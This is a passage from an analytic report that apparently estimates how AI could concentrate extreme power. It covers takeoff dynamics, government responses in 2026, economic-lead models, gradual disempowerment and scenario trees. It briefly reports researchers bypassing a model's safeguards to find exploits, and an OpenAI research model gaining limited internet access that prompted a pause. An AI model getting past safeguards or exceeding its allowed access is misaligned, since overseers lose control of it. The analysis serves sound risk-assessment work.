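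The table below assumes that a single actor holds whichever of these advantages occur.

| Pair of factors | Sign | Mechanism | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software intelligence explosion and fast takeoff | Strongly positive | The explosion is one way to produce a fast takeoff | Fairly strong, from overlapping definitions and simulations; a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the link |
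| Software intelligence explosion and decisive lead | Positive | The leader needs no new chips, so suppliers have little leverage | Moderate for today's concentration of chips; otherwise argument |
| Fast takeoff and decisive lead | Positive if followers are shut out, close to zero if they speed up too | A fixed delay in months becomes a larger gap in capability | Simple arithmetic, plus weak evidence that lags haven't shrunk as progress sped up |
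| Fast takeoff (including a software explosion) and exclusive access | Positive | Release delays cover more progress, and AI replaces the researchers who now need access | Argument |
| Decisive lead and exclusive access | Positive in both directions; outside assessors weaken it | A leader can afford to withhold models, and withholding them slows rivals | Moderate that companies withhold models and protect their methods; weak that access would shrink to a few people |
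| Decisive lead and automated enforcement | Positive | Better military research, and pressure on armies to deploy the results | Argument |
| Exclusive access and automated enforcement | Positive, but weaker if the actor is a company | Superhuman advice and hacking help the holder gain control of loyal forces | Argument, with no measured correlation |
| Fast takeoff (including a software explosion) and automated enforcement | Negative for force at first, probably positive later; surveillance may be positive throughout | Software outruns factories, laws and tests of loyalty, then speeds up military technology | Moderate for the delay, from the Pentagon's schedule; argument for the rest |

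## How governments react to visible capability jumps

Most of the links traced so far make the five factors more likely to occur together, but government reactions could greatly reduce that likelihood. A jump in AI capability large enough to give one company a decisive lead is also large enough to alarm the government with legal authority over that company. The government could restrict the company's models, demand access to them or take the company over. If it usually did so in time, a dramatic jump would give a company a decisive lead less often than the widening capability gap alone would suggest.

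When a government responds to a visible capability jump by intervening, it may only move power from the company to the state. A president who takes charge of the leading AI project gains the company's lead and still commands the army. The same jump can therefore make it less likely that a company ends up with extreme power and more likely that an executive branch does. An estimator has to decide whose power the estimate covers before deciding whether a jump raises or lowers the risk.

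### From oversight to ownership

Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast that the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". *Situational Awareness* describes developments that would make officials take AI seriously, including early automation of software engineers, soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar computing clusters. He expects the Chinese government to notice these developments too. His warning about loyal robotic armies concerns dictators, but it would apply to any executive that controlled a government AGI project. He can only hope that the American constitutional tradition would hold.

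Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, think a government takeover like the Manhattan Project is unlikely. The AI industry has more than a trillion dollars of private funding, and its leading laboratories are part of some of the world's largest companies, so seizing them would meet enormous legal and political resistance. They expect "soft nationalization" instead, in which the government gradually gains control while the companies stay in private hands. They list thirteen sets of measures the government could use, including monitoring a laboratory's daily work, vetting its staff and customers, classifying its research and buying shares.

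One objection is that these obstacles apply only in normal times. A government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way round them, and the result might look just like nationalization. Cheng and Katzke reply that owning a laboratory is different from controlling it, and that the government wants only certain kinds of control. But someone who can decide what the strongest systems do and who may use them doesn't need to own the company, so this reply matters less for an estimate of power concentration than it seems to.

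*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, argues that by mid-2026 soft nationalization was already under way in the United States but formal nationalization was not close. The article describes a likely escalation from reporting and testing, to a government say over who gets access, to classified development and priority for the state's own needs. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. Escalation could speed up if a model crosses a recognized danger threshold, officials learn too late about a major training run, the military depends on the models, or there is a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

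### Whether officials would act in time

People who work on AI alignment disagree sharply about whether governments will intervene in time to matter, with some certain that they won't and others just as certain that they will.

The pessimists point out that most policymakers think about present threats, not superintelligence. One suggestion in the discussion of Cheng and Katzke's essay was that policymakers might need three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers are, with government involvement growing over two to five years. Officials also depend on the companies for most of what they know about AI. The optimists answer that security officials look further ahead than politicians do, that laws on exports and military technology already give them a lot of power, and that a few officials could simply visit each laboratory and ask to follow its progress. They add that an oblivious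 government was most plausible when people expected a takeoff with no warning.

How much warning there is can be put into a simple model. Let T be the time between the moment officials could first notice a jump and the moment the lead becomes decisive. Let τ (tau) be the average time they would need to respond. If no response has come yet, assume that one is equally likely to come in any given month. The chance that it comes in time is then

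P = 1 − exp(−T/τ)

The values below are invented for illustration.

| Average response time, τ | 6-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 28% | 86% |
| 6 months | 63% | 99.8% |

With τ at 18 months, the government has a 28% chance of responding in time to a six-month takeoff. If the jump is so visible that it cuts τ to six months, the chance rises to 63%, which is still below the 86% for a slow takeoff with τ still at 18 months. Only the ratio of T to τ matters in this model, so when a takeoff is six times as fast, the government also has to respond six times as fast to have the same chance. Here τ would have to fall to three months. The argument for negative dependence therefore holds only if alarm speeds up the government's response by a larger factor than the takeoff speeds up AI.

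Secrecy has the opposite effect. If the company hides the jump for four of the six months, T falls to two months, and the chance of a timely response falls back to 28% even for a government with a six-month response time. For the slower government, the chance is 11%.

Assuming a constant monthly chance of response makes a timely government response look too likely, because institutions need some minimum time to act. If officials always take at least three months, and then another 15 on average, the mean is still 18 months, but the chance of responding during a six-month takeoff drops from 28% to 18%. The formula also treats every response as a success. If only half of timely responses would stop the lead from becoming decisive, the result has to be halved.

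### Reactions in 2026

The events of 2026 show how quickly governments and companies react to AI that worries them, and who gains from the reaction. They leave open whether a state would stop a company that gained a decisive lead, because none did that year.

| Reaction | Trigger | Time taken | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank briefing and executive order | Claude Mythos's hacking ability | Same week; eight weeks | Federal agencies gain some access to a company's best models |
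| Export controls on two Claude models | A reported way round safeguards | Three days from release | The executive decides who may use them |
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | A refusal to drop contract terms | Days from the ultimatum | The executive penalises a company for limiting military use |
| Bills in Congress and California | Fear of superintelligence and of runaway AI research | No federal law so far | Would put limits or monitors on companies |
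| OpenAI's pauses | Misbehaving models and security failures | About two weeks each | Slightly reduces the company's own lead |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | The prospect of superintelligence | No agreement so far | Would narrow leads if every developer joined |

On 7 April, in the week Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of banks at five, all systemically important.

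An executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), took eight weeks. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

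The order makes a company's access to its own best models slightly less exclusive by letting security agencies in, but it gives courts, Congress and the public nothing comparable. Because developers choose whether to take part, the scheme would be least effective against a company that wanted to hide a capability jump.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June, in the year's fastest formal reaction, the US government put export controls on both, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The government allowed a set of American organisations to regain access on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

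Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government offered no public evidence against its account. If Anthropic is right, officials acted within three days on a danger that wasn't new, so their response was fast but poorly informed. The formula can't represent that combination because τ measures only speed.

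The controls also covered the use of two released models but not the training of their successors, so a company heading for a decisive lead could have lost customers for 18 days without losing its lead. The executive ended up with more influence than before, as Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and computing power to test them. The Cairo Review describes the decision as improvised by cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House, with no settled rule about who had the authority to make it.

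The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over usage restrictions, not a capability jump. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces it to autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The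 supply-chain risk designation followed within days.

Surveillance and autonomous weapons are the two main forms of automated enforcement, so by restricting both uses Anthropic was acting as a check on the executive, and the executive tried to remove that check. It was already weak, because the restrictions existed only in Anthropic's contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Hegseth also told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. One developer's refusal restrains a government only if the other developers also refuse or are far behind.

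The courts took much longer, and they disagreed. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different statute. The judges split over whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority considered what the company does, not why. On the majority's reading, a supplier can become a security risk by openly enforcing its own contract. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion.

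Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

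The California judgment came six months after the president's order, so in a six-month takeoff it would have arrived at the end. Courts can issue interim orders sooner, but officials would probably call a takeoff a national emergency, and the April decision suggests that judges are least willing to interfere in such emergencies.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, Reason reported that November. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and set up a federal department for AI. A ban that worked would stop any company from gaining a decisive lead through superintelligence, but whoever enforced it would need considerable power over the industry.

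Other proposals are narrower. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that California has unveiled plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and that a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks it covers. They think it is premature to give up on policy, though some people expect that AI could train its own successors as early as next summer. If those people are right, a law passed in 2027 could come too late. Independent monitors would do more than any of the year's executive actions to spread knowledge of a capability jump beyond the company and the White House.

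Companies can react to what they see in their own models long before a government knows about it. In August OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks, and it announced new security rules after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the rules call for automated monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's account of its safety work describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These reaction times are far shorter than any government's, but the company chooses whether to react, and it may be the actor at risk of concentrating power.

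A leading company that pauses also loses some of its lead. If it stopped completely for two weeks while a rival carried on at the recent pace of progress, the rival's effective compute would grow by about 9%, or by a factor of 2.4 at ten times that pace. A company would therefore lose more ground by pausing alone during a fast takeoff, when there may be most reason to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping, though both have slowed some releases and the leading companies have signed a joint letter on "pacing".

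A shared limit could reduce that drawback. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for one in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested measuring it by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If the leading developer had to wait at each step, others could catch up, as they would if software progress reached a natural limit. Altman and Brockman also write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

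But the plan depends on competitors agreeing to it and reporting honest figures for models that outsiders can't see. A secret project that ignored the limit would gain on everyone who kept to it, so the agreement would make a decisive lead more likely.

### Executive action arrives first

The 2026 cases suggest that τ varies. Officials using powers they already had took days or weeks to act. Court judgments took about six months, and Congress has passed neither of the two bills.

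Suppose, with invented figures, that the response time τ is two months for executive action and 24 months for legislation. In a 36-month takeoff, the probability of arriving in time is almost 100% for executive action and 78% for legislation. In a six-month takeoff, the probabilities fall to 95% and 22%. The president and the agencies would therefore usually respond to a fast takeoff without new laws defining their powers or assigning oversight.

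Even the two-month figure may be too optimistic, because the fast reactions all concerned models or disputes that were already public. If a company had hidden a large jump in 2026, nobody could have measured how long the government failed to notice it, so the visible cases make officials look quicker than they would be against a secretive company. Restricting a released product is also easier than stopping a decisive lead.

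### Company power and executive power

The following numbers, again invented, illustrate the change of sign. Suppose a company's chance of gaining extreme power after a fast takeoff is 10% if the government doesn't respond in time and 2% if it does. The executive branch's chance is 2% without a timely response and 8% with one, because the response gives it control of the leading systems. Suppose also that a more visible jump raises the chance of a timely response from 28% to 63%, as in the model above.

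| Who gains extreme power | 28% chance of response | 63% chance of response |
|---|---|---|
| A company | about 8% | about 5% |
| The executive branch | about 4% | about 6% |
| Either | about 11% | about 11% |

The risk from a company falls by more than a third and the risk from the executive rises by more than half, while the total hardly changes. Someone who asked about only one of these risks would report either a strong protective effect, for companies, or a dangerous one, for the executive.

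In this example, a timely response removes eight percentage points of company risk, so it lowers the total risk only if it adds fewer than eight points of executive risk. If it gave the executive a 12% chance of extreme power instead of 8%, visibility would raise the total.

Much of the political argument is about these two quantities. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that a technology this dangerous can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and treats the demand for it as the latest of many calls for political control of new technology. Neither gives a probability. Ackerman's case is strongest if company leaders face few other checks, and R Street's is strongest if the executive branch faces few other checks.

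The 8% estimate for the executive should depend on how the government responds. A government that took over the leading project, classified it and answered to nobody would combine the project's lead, exclusive access to its models and an existing army. The same takeover would be much less dangerous if Congress controlled the money, courts could hear complaints and independent monitors could see the models. Legislation and court rulings are slow, so 8% might be fair for a three-year takeoff but too low for a six-month one. Fast takeoff and concentration of power in the executive would then be more positively correlated than if one figure applied at every takeoff speed.

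A visible jump also alarms other governments, which can't regulate an American company but can copy it, steal from it or build up their own, making a worldwide decisive lead harder to keep. The Cairo Review warns that the more American companies describe their models as dangerous and call for a lasting advantage over China, the more reason Beijing has to treat those companies as part of a national-security project, which pushes both governments to pull their AI companies closer. China is also less likely to seize its companies outright, since it can already steer them through licensing, procurement and its control over computing power, and a heavier hand might drive away the engineers it needs. Because ownership of the companies may never change, an estimator looking for signs of state control there should watch who has the final say over the strongest models.

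## Gradual routes that need no fast takeoff

Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely may conclude that extreme power concentration is unlikely too. That follows only if power is very unlikely to concentrate when AI progresses slowly. The total has two parts:

P(concentration) = P(fast) × P(concentration given fast) + P(not fast) × P(concentration given not fast)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fast takeoff, and that the chance of power concentration is 20% with one and 5% without one (all invented figures). The fast route then contributes 2 percentage points and the gradual route 4.5, for a total risk of 6.5%. The gradual route contributes more because a future without a fast takeoff is nine times as likely as one with it.

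News about takeoff speed can change the total by at most the difference between the two conditional probabilities, here 15 points. Raising P(fast) by ten points adds 1.5 points to the total. If both conditionals were 5%, forecasts of takeoff speed would not affect the total. Someone who expects a sudden jump to alarm governments and slow erosion to go unnoticed might think concentration is more likely without a fast takeoff, in which case evidence for a fast takeoff would lower their estimate.

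"Not fast" covers both steady progress and a stall in which AI stops improving. In a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level forever. The 5% might therefore be an average of a 0.5% risk if AI stalls (40% likely) and an 8% risk if it progresses steadily (60% likely), though these numbers are also invented. Nearly all of the gradual risk would then come from AI that keeps improving until it can do most human work.

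### An economic lead that compounds

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models how an early lead in AI could become permanent through ordinary economic growth. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its gains compound faster than a follower can catch up. This is weaker than a decisive lead, because a country could be far richer than its rivals and still be unable to coerce them.

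The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they deploy AI (z), their hardware capacity (h) and their income (y). All are on a logarithmic scale, so zero means parity. Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

dh/dt = λh·h + μ·y

The Greek letters have different meanings than in Davidson and Houlden's model. A negative λ closes a gap, as when rivals copy technology or build their own data centres. Three other terms widen gaps. Deployment produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages wider deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, a further term reduces deployment.

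Setting the first two rates to zero gives the point at which copying exactly cancels learning. There, β·z = −λx·x and ρ·x = −λz·z, and multiplying the two equations gives βρ = λxλz. When both λs are negative, the gap widens if

βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. If each gap would halve in about three and a half years when left alone, both λs are −0.2 and their product is 0.04. The lead then compounds if β and ρ are both above 0.2. In that case, the leader pulls away even if rivals constantly copy it and AI does not speed up its own development.

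Eventually the leader may run short of chips, data centres or electricity. Only AI that actually runs produces experience, so the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap in the first equation. If capital also moves quickly to wherever it earns most, the lead compounds when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With strong learning (β = 0.9) and both λs at −0.2, the gap closes unless μ exceeds about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means putting roughly 3.6% of GDP a year into AI infrastructure. Above that level, the leader can use its income to buy hardware faster than rivals can erode its advantage. A hardware shortage can therefore both slow the leader and protect it.

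### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment. Each run drew its parameters at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology gap | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of past research at the low end, estimates of automated AI research at the high end |
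| λz, deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh, hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| β and ρ, learning and deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| μ, income spent on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending up to wartime mobilisation |
| Head start | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months | Chosen scenarios |

About 21% of runs converged. In the rest, the gap would keep widening, but often slowly. Sytsma therefore looked separately at the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. Roughly half of all runs reached it. In the divergent runs that didn't, the income gap averaged only about 30% after 20 years.

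A positive λx means that a technology gap widens by itself, and Sytsma counts any such run as containing an intelligence explosion. These runs always diverge, so an explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage. It isn't necessary, because 82 runs reached the 100-fold gap without one. The hardware loop drove 80 of these and the flywheel only two. The flywheel condition is easy to meet, since βρ averages 0.25 across the ranges and λxλz can't exceed 0.11 when λx and λz are both negative. But a pure flywheel usually stops because growing deployment soon runs into the hardware limit.

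Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, for example through export controls. "Ecosystem containment" keeps its products out of other markets.

| Runs that reached a 100-fold gap | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,942 | 82 |
| Median time to reach it | about 10 years | about 14.5 years |
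| Prevented by weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Prevented by medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Prevented by strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Prevented by strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the explosion runs, where strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it starts early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because even at a fivefold gap, strengthening denial from weak to strong triples its success rate, and strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points.

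### Reading the results as conditional probabilities

Explosion runs make up 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, partly because of the range chosen for λx. About 62.5% of that range is positive, so the design gives an explosion a 62.5% chance before any competition begins. This implies that about 78% of explosion runs reached the gap, against 5.5% of the rest. If an explosion has only a 10% chance, the two-route formula gives a 12.7% total chance of a 100-fold gap, and runs without an explosion supply almost two-fifths of that risk instead of 4%.

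Even the 5.5% is probably too low for futures without a fast takeoff, because a slightly positive λx is compatible with fairly steady progress. Suppose, using an invented cutoff, that only values above 0.25 count as a fast takeoff. About 1,250 runs would lie above it. If all of them reached the 100-fold gap, nearly 700 of the runs with smaller positive values must have reached it too. Together with the 82, those runs make up at least 28% of all runs at or below the cutoff.

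Sytsma also assumed no correlation among the parameters, but correlation can raise or lower the chance that the lead compounds. In an example with invented values, λx and λz are each either −0.3 or −0.1 with equal probability, so rivals catch up quickly or slowly in each area. If the two are independent, their product is 0.09 a quarter of the time, 0.03 half the time and 0.01 a quarter of the time. With βρ at 0.02, the lead compounds only when the product is 0.01, which is 25% of cases. If the two always match, perhaps because leaks and open markets help rivals with both, the product is equally likely to be 0.09 or 0.01, and the lead compounds in 50% of cases. With βρ at 0.05, the same correlation lowers the figure from 75% to 50%.

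In this example, correlation raises the probability of a rare outcome and lowers that of a common one. 100-fold gaps were rare in the runs without an explosion, so making slow copying, strong learning and heavy reinvestment more likely to occur together would probably raise the 5.5% figure. Some correlations would lower it. For example, a leader that hides its best models makes them harder to copy but learns less from users, so slow copying may come with weak learning. Sytsma reports no runs with correlated draws, so the size of either effect is unknown.

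Using the results as probabilities of extreme power concentration would be a bigger mistake than ignoring the correlations. Sytsma notes in a summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that the model traces income, not military or geopolitical power, and leaves out alliances and most institutional responses. It also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour and assumes that AI remains under control. Depending on its politics, a bloc could become 100 times richer than its rival and still share power widely among its own citizens.

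### When states and companies no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because institutions depend on human work. Wages account for about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending for about 70%. States depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials.

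AI could weaken people's influence over companies and governments without any sudden jump in capability and without anyone planning it. A company replaces workers because its competitors have done so, and an army automates because a rival state might. Workers then lose the leverage that strikes gave them, and the government depends less on taxpayers. Elections may continue while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

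Kulveit and colleagues argue that when other institutions try to correct a failing one, they can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the proceeds on lobbying and public persuasion. If this is right, economic and political disempowerment are more likely to occur together than if they were independent.

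The **intelligence curse** is a version of this argument based on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government funded by oil revenue gains little by educating its citizens, and one funded by AI revenue might gain even less, because AI could also replace the human soldiers and administrators that oil states still need. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, and argues that governments must pass it before they lose their incentive to help citizens.

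*Position* overstates how uniform the resource curse is when it says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. But a single autocrat ruled each country for decades, so Oman's people became healthier without gaining much power. Norway, which was a stable democracy long before it found oil, avoided both poverty and autocracy. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. So the strength of a country's institutions when AI takes over most work may matter more than how much of the work it takes over.

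Hadshar expects deliberate power-seeking to play a larger part than Kulveit and colleagues do. In the interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but parties choose their candidates using AI systems run by big technology companies. The systems favour candidates who suit those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the most generous payments. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, but voters see little reason to object because they are getting richer.

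Her account also depends on people losing their ability to understand what is happening. If events move too fast for anyone to follow without AI, journalists and judges will have to rely on AI systems to select and interpret information, and those systems may be biased towards their makers. Qureshi asked why people wouldn't distrust them. Hadshar answered that people would stop using extremely unreliable AI, so it might be safer than AI that is subtly biased but useful enough to keep using.

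These arguments establish plausible mechanisms, but they don't give a value for P(concentration given not fast). Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, but that is a different outcome from power concentration. If most people gradually lose power, it may go to a few owners, to AI systems, or to institutions that nobody really directs, and only the first of these is extreme power concentration. To use invented figures, if gradual disempowerment had a 15% chance in slow futures and a third of those cases left a small group in charge, the probability to use in the formula would be 5%.

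Loss of influence must also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. Citizens who have stopped paying attention to politics, but could still vote out the government and take control of its AI systems, are not permanently disempowered.

### Whether slow change leaves time to respond

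Sytsma's 14.5-year path to a 100-fold gap would span three or four US presidential elections. In that time, courts could hear many cases, rivals could build their own data centres, and even a legislature that takes two years to respond would have several chances to act. Most people who hold power today would lose it if a small group took over, so they have a reason to resist.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse, such as money buying influence that brings in more money, but leaving out resistance that slows the process, such as protests, new political coalitions and refusal to use the technology. People also react to what they expect AI to do, so opposition could begin before most of the harm occurs. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice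 and coordinate, and propose countermeasures. But they spend much more effort explaining why resistance might fail than estimating how often it would succeed.

Resistance could be abrupt and could also concentrate power. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause an abrupt social break. Mass unrest might force a government to regulate AI companies or give it an excuse to automate its police.

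Others doubt that officials would use the extra time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments keep rushing to rescue collapsing industries while nobody deals with the slow decline of people's role in the economy, which doesn't look like an emergency in any single year. The scenario isn't evidence of how often governments behave this way, but it does reveal a weakness in the earlier model of response times. That model measures from the point when officials could first notice a jump, and a gradual process may never contain one.

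People may also lose the ability to respond while they wait. In an invented example, if the yearly rate of effective responses starts at 10% and stays there, the chance of at least one within 20 years is 86%. If the rate instead falls by about a fifth each year as voters and workers lose leverage, the chance is only 39%, and waiting another century would add almost nothing. Slow change therefore helps a great deal only if institutions keep their strength.

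Slow change also leaves more time to build automated armed forces. Building them could take longer than a sudden software explosion lasts, but that delay is only a minor obstacle to concentration over 14 years. An estimator who thinks fast takeoff is unlikely should therefore not lower the probability of automated enforcement by the same proportion.

### Substitutes, and routes that feed each other

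A future either contains a fast takeoff or doesn't, so the two routes in the formula can't both occur, and evidence against a fast takeoff makes the gradual route more likely. With the conditional probabilities used at the start of this section, lowering P(fast) from 30% to 10% cuts the fast route's contribution from 6 points to 2 but raises the gradual route's from 3.5 to 4.5. The total risk therefore falls by 3 points, from 9.5% to 6.5%, rather than by the full 4 points removed from the fast route.

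An actor seeking power can also substitute one route for the other. If it fails to win the race for the most capable AI, it could still deploy more AI and build more data centres than its rivals. Sytsma's summary suggests that China might gain an advantage this way. If so, export controls aimed only at the most advanced models would block only the first route. An estimate that lowers the risk of a decisive lead because of such controls shouldn't lower the risk from the gradual route by the same amount.

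Gradual changes can also make a later fast takeoff more likely to concentrate power. A fast takeoff in 2040 might follow years in which governments had automated their armies, companies had replaced most of their staff and voters had lost influence. Whoever gained the lead would then face weaker opposition than in 2028. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of an early fast takeoff, which leads to concentration 15% of the time, and a 10% chance of a late one, which does so 30% of the time. If the remaining futures carry a 5% risk, the total risk is 8.5%. Using 15% for both takeoffs would give 7%. Gradual changes could also lower the risk from a late takeoff, if years of visible harm led to strict limits on AI companies before it began.

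A brief burst of progress can also start a slow concentration of power. The leader may pull ahead for a year or two and earn enough to keep outspending everyone on hardware after it loses its technical advantage. In Sytsma's simulations with fast-moving capital, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%. With slow-moving capital, the share rose from 39% to 58%. The danger may therefore remain even if followers catch up in capability a year after an explosion, and estimators who ask only whether the leader still has the best model may miss its lead in income and data centres.

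How much each route matters is still poorly understood. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the 80,000 Hours profile, lists the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse among the open questions. Estimators who count only the fast route implicitly set the probability of concentration given no fast takeoff to zero. Until there is better evidence, a wide range is more honest than zero.

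## Drawing the dependences as scenario trees and Bayesian networks

To calculate a joint probability, an estimator has to know the sign of each link between factors and also decide which factors influence one another directly and which are related only through something else. Two kinds of diagram help with this. A scenario tree puts events in order, with a conditional probability on each branch. A Bayesian network has an arrow for each direct influence and a table of probabilities for each factor.

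### Scenario trees

A scenario tree splits at each event. The first split might separate futures with a software intelligence explosion from futures without one, and each of those might split again on whether a fast takeoff happens. The probability on each branch is conditional on everything earlier on the same path, so by the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that whole future. The probability of any event is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that contain it.

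Engineers call this an event tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. A reactor tree might start with a loss of coolant and split on whether each safety system works. The 1975 study also used fault trees, which start from the disaster and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For power concentration, fault trees are useful for listing possible routes, and event trees for putting probabilities on them. Both work best when people can list the failures in advance, which is much easier for a reactor than for AI.

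Carlsmith's estimate of AI takeover follows a single path through a scenario tree, because it stops wherever a premise fails. Drawing the other branches makes it easier to notice other routes to takeover.

The estimator can also ask different questions on different branches. The question of whether a government responds to a capability jump in time applies only to paths with a jump. On other paths, the estimator might ask how long an economic lead has been compounding.

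The order of the splits affects how hard the probabilities are to judge. Most people would find it easier to estimate the chance of a lead given an explosion than the chance of an explosion given a lead.

### Bayesian networks

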